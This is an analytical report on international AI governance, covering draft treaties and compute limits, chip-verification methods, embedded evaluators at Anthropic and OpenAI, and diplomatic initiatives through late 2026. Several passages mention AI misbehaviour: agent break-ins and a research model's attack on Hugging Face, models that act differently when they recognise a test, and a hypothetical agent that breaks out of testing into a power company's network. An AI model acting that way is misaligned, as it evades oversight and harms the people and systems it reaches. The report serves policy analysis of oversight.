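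The provision for using force is the most dangerous part of the draft. A country that stayed out would not be bound by the agreement and could treat the bombing of its data centre as an act of war. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but stretches it to cover force used before anyone has attacked. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it works by consensus, so it is unlikely to find that China or the United States acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues argue that governments frightened enough to sign would use force against a rogue project anyway, and that written conditions might restrain them. That is plausible, but the conditions could also make an attack look more legitimate.

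Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it accepts international inspections.

Article XV lets a member leave after 12 months' notice, but only once it has given up or disabled its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that requires so much of a departing member. A government that leaves to train a forbidden model has a strong reason to keep its chips, so in practice the clause would depend on the threat of sanctions or force. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

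### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. If the institutes concluded that it did, governments would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would not ban training at any particular scale. It would ideally cover military models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

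This design gives up much less if advanced AI turns out to be manageable, because labs that pass can continue. But it relies heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to make tests reliable or comprehensive, and they cite a statement by the British institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes took the burden of proof literally, they might have to pause every frontier model, and the treaty would work much like MIRI's. If they accepted a reasonable effort as proof, they could approve a dangerous model. The result would depend on how much doubt each institute tolerated, and an institute that answers to the government of the lab's home country would be under pressure to tolerate a lot.

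*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a simpler ban two years before MIRI's draft. The ban also starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Unlike the MIRI agreement, it would forbid using and possessing models above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. Members would review the cap every year in Geneva and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

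Other proposals set different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found some that would start regulation at 10²¹ FLOP and others that would start as high as 10²⁵, the level preferred by PauseAI, a campaign group. A cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the lowest threshold in 42 minutes and the highest in nine and a half months. This range suggests that nobody has good evidence for any particular number.

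### The red lines that governments did not draw

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked for bans on particular uses and behaviours, which avoided the problem of setting numerical limits. Its examples include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, and releasing uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. It urged governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese lab Z.ai also signed.

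The campaign did not endorse any specific red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made its text easier to sign, since people worried about surveillance and people worried about extinction could both support it. But it meant governments had to do nearly all the negotiating in 15 months.

Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and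 work towards a framework for managing its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), a timetable that runs almost a year past the campaign's deadline.

### How the limits would end

A government will hesitate to sign a ban if it cannot see how the ban would end. MIRI's agreement has no expiry date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

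In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties. None of the treaties he surveyed lists conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early. Finke then judged several possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily states could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before.

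A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and labs could spend the waiting period preparing to race. The limits could instead end after a period without AI accidents. However, a good record with restricted models is weak evidence of how safe unrestricted ones would be, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause an accident. The condition that best tracks the danger is progress in safety research and in society's readiness. But experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough, and a state might refuse to let a panel of them decide.

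Finke recommends that the limits apply for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI acting beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so a member could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

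The plan asks governments to commit for five years instead of several decades, which makes it much easier to accept. Its weakness is that a member that wants to resume the race can make talks fail by rejecting every proposed condition, then refuse the extension and wait. The cap would also be much less effective by then, because Finke assumes a limit on compute without a ban on research. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the fifth year would match one that needs about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model. Researchers would have less compute for experiments under a cap, which might slow progress but would not stop it.

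### Would a halt be worth its cost?

The main argument for a halt is that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, as they did with aircraft, but they could not learn from an accident that permanently took control away from humans. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A halt would give researchers time to work on alignment. Waiting would make a halt harder to enforce, because there would be more chips and more owners of them.

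A halt would give up everything that more capable AI would have done in the meantime. Disagreement over whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much a halt would reduce the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose it lowers that risk by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that the AI it prevents would have avoided 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, mostly through better medicine. The halt would then result in three million additional deaths a year, which would exceed the lives saved after about 27 years. If it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, this would take less than three years. Counting future generations would make the case for a halt much stronger, and so would counting the medical research that the draft still allows.

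On the first set of numbers, Finke's five years would easily be worth it, while a halt of several decades would need to reduce the risk by more than one point. But a halt reduces the risk only if it holds. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The members would then have given up their lead to whichever government cared least about the danger. The draft therefore includes strong measures against outsiders, and a weaker version, without the chip controls and the threat of force, could be worse than no agreement.

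Critics can also object that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this but answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, because as few as one to ten people might control it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

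They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Scholefield and colleagues similarly concede that the public and policymakers may have to see the risk differently before the conditional treaty is possible, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a modest test of that idea, and in the United States they led to a voluntary accord. Even the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke.

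MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it, and that a text should be ready when that happens. The *Summary* expects governments to adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. Later they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 could plausibly produce the early steps, which would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to a ban.

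## Could anyone check that labs and states comply?

If a government promises not to start a large training run, its rivals have to trust it unless they can check. To verify limits on computing power, inspectors need to find out who holds the advanced chips and what they are used for. An agreement on safety standards also needs outsiders who can test the models and see how the lab handles them. Inspectors could count chips today, but they would struggle to establish what a chip had computed. Outsiders get access to labs only on terms that the labs accept.

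Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips by how close they are to being usable. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or a commercial system. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. Some mechanisms get two ratings because a simple version will be ready long before one that could withstand someone determined to cheat.

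### Who holds the chips

Belfield proposed a registry that would track each chip from the factory until it was destroyed, and Ansari rates this kind of registry as near-term. In 2023 only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel made leading-edge chips, so the registry would have few factories to cover. But it would record only who should have each chip, so someone would still have to check in person that they have it.

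Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a company's 100,000 declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Physical inspection is already technically feasible, but it takes a lot of labour and can't detect what happens after the inspectors leave.

Between visits, timed signals could show roughly where the chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that Nvidia's H100 already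 contains secure hardware that could sign the replies. A software version is feasible in the near term, but one with strong protection against tampering requires research and development.

These methods work only for declared chips. To find undeclared ones, inspectors would have to rely on the size of the site. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to about 70 megawatts before cooling, more than 50,000 American homes use. Electricity records and infrared images can reveal a site that large, but the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric kettles. Inspectors also cannot tell from power use whether a site is training AI or running climate simulations or other heavy computing, so they would still have to visit the sites they identify. According to Ansari, nobody has published how often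 this method would raise a false alarm.

### What the chips are doing

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can use these records to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. In tests that Ansari describes, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs for officials to investigate. The tests also assumed a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically measured how the software performs when the operator is trying to hide something.

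A meter on the chip would count the operations the chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. One stronger design scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip.

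The main obstacle to metering is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that metered chips would need another four years to become common enough. If the companies started now, metered chips would be common enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A meter measures how much computation took place, but not what it produced. Proofs of training are meant to verify what it produced. At intervals during training, the lab saves a copy of the model's weights and a record of the data used since the last copy. It sends the verifier a hash of each copy, a short digital fingerprint that wouldn't match if anyone later changed the copy. The verifier later picks a stretch of the training at random, repeats it from one saved copy, and checks whether the result agrees with the next copy.

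A match is good evidence that the lab trained the model as declared, but getting that evidence takes a lot of computing. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 29 days on the 1,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples. The verifier also has to handle the lab's weights and data, which are its most valuable secrets. Shavit, who adapted the idea for regulators, therefore proposed running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari rates the method "requires R&D".

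Trusted execution environments might protect the secrets better. These are sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner cannot read or alter. A lab could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had stayed below a compute threshold, without showing anyone the model. However, existing versions on AI chips do not work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

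Some proposals go beyond checking and would build an off-switch into every chip, so that it stops working unless its digital licence is periodically renewed. This requires R&D, but Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. Many states would refuse to depend on hardware that a few chip-producing countries could turn off. Several governments could hold the keys jointly, but no prototype of such a system exists.

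| Rating | Who holds the chips | What the chips are doing | Restricting their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; analysis of trade data | Cloud billing records; software that classifies work, if the operator cooperates; coarse power monitoring | Cloud providers refusing customers; export controls on chips; limits on chip-making equipment; licences based on companies' own reports |
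| Near-term | Chip registries; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers | Classification that resists evasion; power monitoring that identifies AI; remote checks using existing commercial hardware | Limits on the size of clusters; full controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D | Location checks built into hardware | On-chip metering; proofs of training; trusted execution environments; sealed monitoring processors; remote checks that could withstand a state | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences that the chip enforces |
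| Speculative | None | None | Joint approval of training runs with cryptographic keys; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Until they exist, a compute limit would depend on people in data centres reading code and logs. Two governments that badly wanted an agreement could manage that at a few dozen very large sites, but would find it much harder at the thousands of smaller clusters that a strict limit would also cover.

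### How better methods wear down a limit

Even if compute could be measured perfectly, a fixed limit would restrict what labs can build less each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If that continues, a lab that obeyed their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could after three years train a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much compute today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly three times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

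The real rate may now be much higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR measured ability on well-specified tasks, which also depends on a lab's compute, so its figure does not directly show how fast methods are improving. But if methods have sped up in proportion, a year now brings as much progress as two did before, and the compute needed falls ninefold each year.

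| Years after the limit starts | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in today's terms, at threefold a year | At ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

At the faster rate, a treaty that bans all frontier training today would, in three years, permit models well above California's threshold for a frontier model. This projection is very uncertain, because on the same assumption METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a three-year gain of between about 70 and 20,000 times.

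Officials could lower the limit every year to compensate. At threefold a year, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the third year, which would outlaw the hospital group's X-ray model from the previous section. At ninefold, it would have to fall to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by then, which 16 chips can reach in two and a half days. The treaty would then restrict university departments as well as the handful of companies it first covered.

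METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is some relief for treaty supporters. If the guess is right, an agreement that restricted how labs use AI in their own research would also keep its compute limit effective for longer. But counting training operations would not enforce that restriction, because the models would already exist.

Post-training weakens a compute limit too. According to Ansari, it usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to make the model, and so many developers do it that regulators could not track them all. Ansari therefore expects that regulators will need to test what a model can do, alongside any limit on compute.

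### Testing models from outside

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its biological, cyber and software-development abilities and checked how well its safeguards worked. A test like this shows what testers could get a nearly finished model to do in the time they had.

Outside testing at the usual stage would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company behaves, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that outside evaluators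 need the same access as employees. It would like to provide such evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports its argument.

Labs had already begun to give outsiders some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning the models produce before they answer. METR could then compare several companies in one exercise, which an international standard would require. In September, after the agent incidents, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

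### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

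OpenAI announced its own pilot a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Evaluator and lab | What it may see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Redactions in set categories; no veto |
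| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, over four months | Redactions of confidential information; what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and requests for delay |
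| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, plus selected tests and safety documents, over six weeks | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Apollo Research has a similar right to report under its own agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of that agreement.

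Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several safety researchers thought the pilot fell well short. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal company messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

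The most serious restriction applies to internal-only models, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face damage. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal-only model, its full report would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version could not mention the finding, so a foreign government reading it would not learn about the problem.

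When evaluators see more of a lab's internal information, readers may have to take more of their report on trust. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including figures on training compute. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report.

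Some evidence suggests that the trust is reasonable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A reviewer that Anthropic controlled would probably not have disclosed the finding about the threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report.

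Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that, by its own account, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, which seems to me the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

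A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company could not withdraw. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Evaluators would also need common methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. An agent is a model plus the software around it, and a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. If an American evaluator tested only the model and a Chinese evaluator tested the whole agent, neither government could tell whose lab was meeting the standard.

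### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA's basic method is to have a state declare its nuclear material, then send inspectors to compare the declaration with what is there. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

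Much of this would work for chips. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few very expensive plants, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a large nuclear facility. Ansari also borrows the IAEA's idea that equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. A state might be able to alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical. This advantage may not last, because China is investing heavily in making its own advanced chips, and every new manufacturer outside the system would make a registry less complete.

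The nuclear comparison is weaker for what the chips produce. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If bomb design improved threefold a year, as AI methods are estimated to, that figure would drop to about 300 grams in three years. Nuclear material also leaves traces. Before 1991 the agency inspected the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. It later gained wider powers, including taking swabs that can pick up tiny particles of uranium. Copying a model leaves no such particles, and inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a copy of the weights on an ordinary storage drive.

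AI chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium. Very few businesses need the uranium, so finding some in an unexpected place is alarming in itself. Hospitals, banks and film studios all have good reasons to use AI chips, so inspectors would have to check how the chips were being used.

Secrecy may cause the most trouble between states. An inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead, but an evaluator may need to know how a lab trained a frontier model to judge whether it is safe. That is also the information the lab's competitors most want. When Anthropic invited in an outside organisation, it withheld such evidence from readers of the organisation's report. It would be very unlikely to show more to a Chinese inspector, and Chinese labs would have the same worry about American inspectors. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety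 cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

The IAEA also works only with the consent of states, and it cannot shut down a reactor. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger system, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They doubt a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint.

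## Which governments want binding international standards, and which do not?

The American government opposes international control of AI, and most frontier labs are American. China supports global rules made through the United Nations, but its diplomats talk more about every country's right to develop AI than about limits on labs. About two dozen other governments want common safety standards, and most of them are willing to explore an international body that could help verify compliance. Nothing these governments have launched so far would legally bind a frontier lab.

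### The call from 21 countries

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the text a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

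None of the five developers with the most computing capacity is headquartered in a country that signed the Call. Signing was therefore easy, because other countries' companies would bear most of the cost of stricter testing. But countries without labs also have good reason to want such rules. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, signed two days before he told the public that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal.

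The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

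The request for mandatory testing depends on legislatures, because a company cannot make its own tests mandatory. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires tests of the largest models, but countries such as Canada and Australia would have to pass new laws. A requirement to test models before deployment would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

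The proposed institution resembles the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues designed, with the added task of convening states. Suppose governments chose as their threshold a model that can do most AI research without human help. When a lab's tests showed that a model had reached it, the lab would have to report the result, and the institution would then call a meeting. Governments would need to have agreed in advance what to do next, such as requiring stronger containment. Otherwise they would start negotiating when they had the least time. The Call does not specify these details or commit anyone to founding the institution.

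### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. On that reasoning, frontier AI affects international security and falls within the Council's remit.

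If other members accept this argument, it could have legal consequences, because the Council can bind every UN member without each one ratifying a treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make its labs test whether their models would help someone build a biological weapon. It would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The September meeting was only a briefing, and the American speech suggests that such a resolution would fail.

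Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned against a drift towards global governance and argued that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. A year earlier, the United States had come out against all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Self-interest probably explains part of this position, since an international rule would mostly restrain American companies and give other governments a say over an industry that the United States leads.

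Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. He also wanted international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, which would let any one of them block a rule.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a broadly supported global governance framework built mainly through the UN, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He asked states to align their rules and technical standards and to cooperate across borders in emergencies. He also criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology and defended every country's right to choose its own AI products. Two months later he told the Council to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China could achieve most of these aims without placing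 new requirements on its labs.

France and Britain were more direct about regulation. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI's capabilities must grow in step with people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write rules together at the UN. Britain's foreign secretary argued that countries would get AI's largest benefits only once regulation was in place. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head two American labs, also asked the Council for common standards. Their position was closer to France's than to that of their own government.

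### The American-Chinese incident channel

Three days after Kratsios spoke, the United States and China announced limited cooperation on AI. At a summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The United States could accept this without changing its position because the channel gives no international body power over labs.

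Suppose an AI agent from an American lab breaks out of a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers, and their government has to decide whether the United States has attacked it. If American officials can quickly explain that the lab has lost control of the agent and is shutting it down, China has less reason to retaliate.

The officials can do this only if the lab has noticed the accident and told them, so the channel would be only as fast as the labs' monitoring and reporting. Chinese officials would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had launched a real attack could give the same explanation.

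China's one-page summary of the summit gave few details. The channel appears to rest on a political promise, so neither government would break a treaty by staying silent. The November dialogue was an obvious occasion to agree on what counts as an incident and who should answer the call, but it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced. Trade disputes could also disrupt the channel, and the summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months.

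### From Paris to Manchester

Britain, France and Japan were not among the Call's first signatories, but on 9 November they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

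The declaration includes commitments that the Call leaves out. Developers promise a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, which would cover a system like OpenAI's research model. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would make labs easier to compare.

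The strongest wording is a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Its effect depends on what standards exist, and the American federal government has set or recognised few for OpenAI and Anthropic to comply with. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the text provides no penalty for signatories that break their commitments.

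Britain wants a wider agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. Stanciuc reported that in September Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its relations with Washington, Brussels and Beijing and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that world leaders should agree on four guardrails in a Manchester Compact, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

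The day before, the institute's directors had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If they are right, the compact would have to specify what a lab may do with a model that passes every available test but may still not act as intended.

The G20 includes the governments whose consent matters most, but its declarations need consensus and do not legally bind its members. If Trump rejects the compact, Britain can weaken it until he accepts, or take it to a smaller group. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. A coalition could agree sooner, but without Washington it would leave out the government with the most direct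 power over frontier labs. Britain has already started building support with the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

Burnham's government plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is hard to defend, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Parliament could bind one of the world's largest labs without anyone else's consent. British diplomats would then have a working law to show other governments. The best argument for waiting is that Google might respond to strict British rules by moving research to the United States, where it already has staff and data centres.

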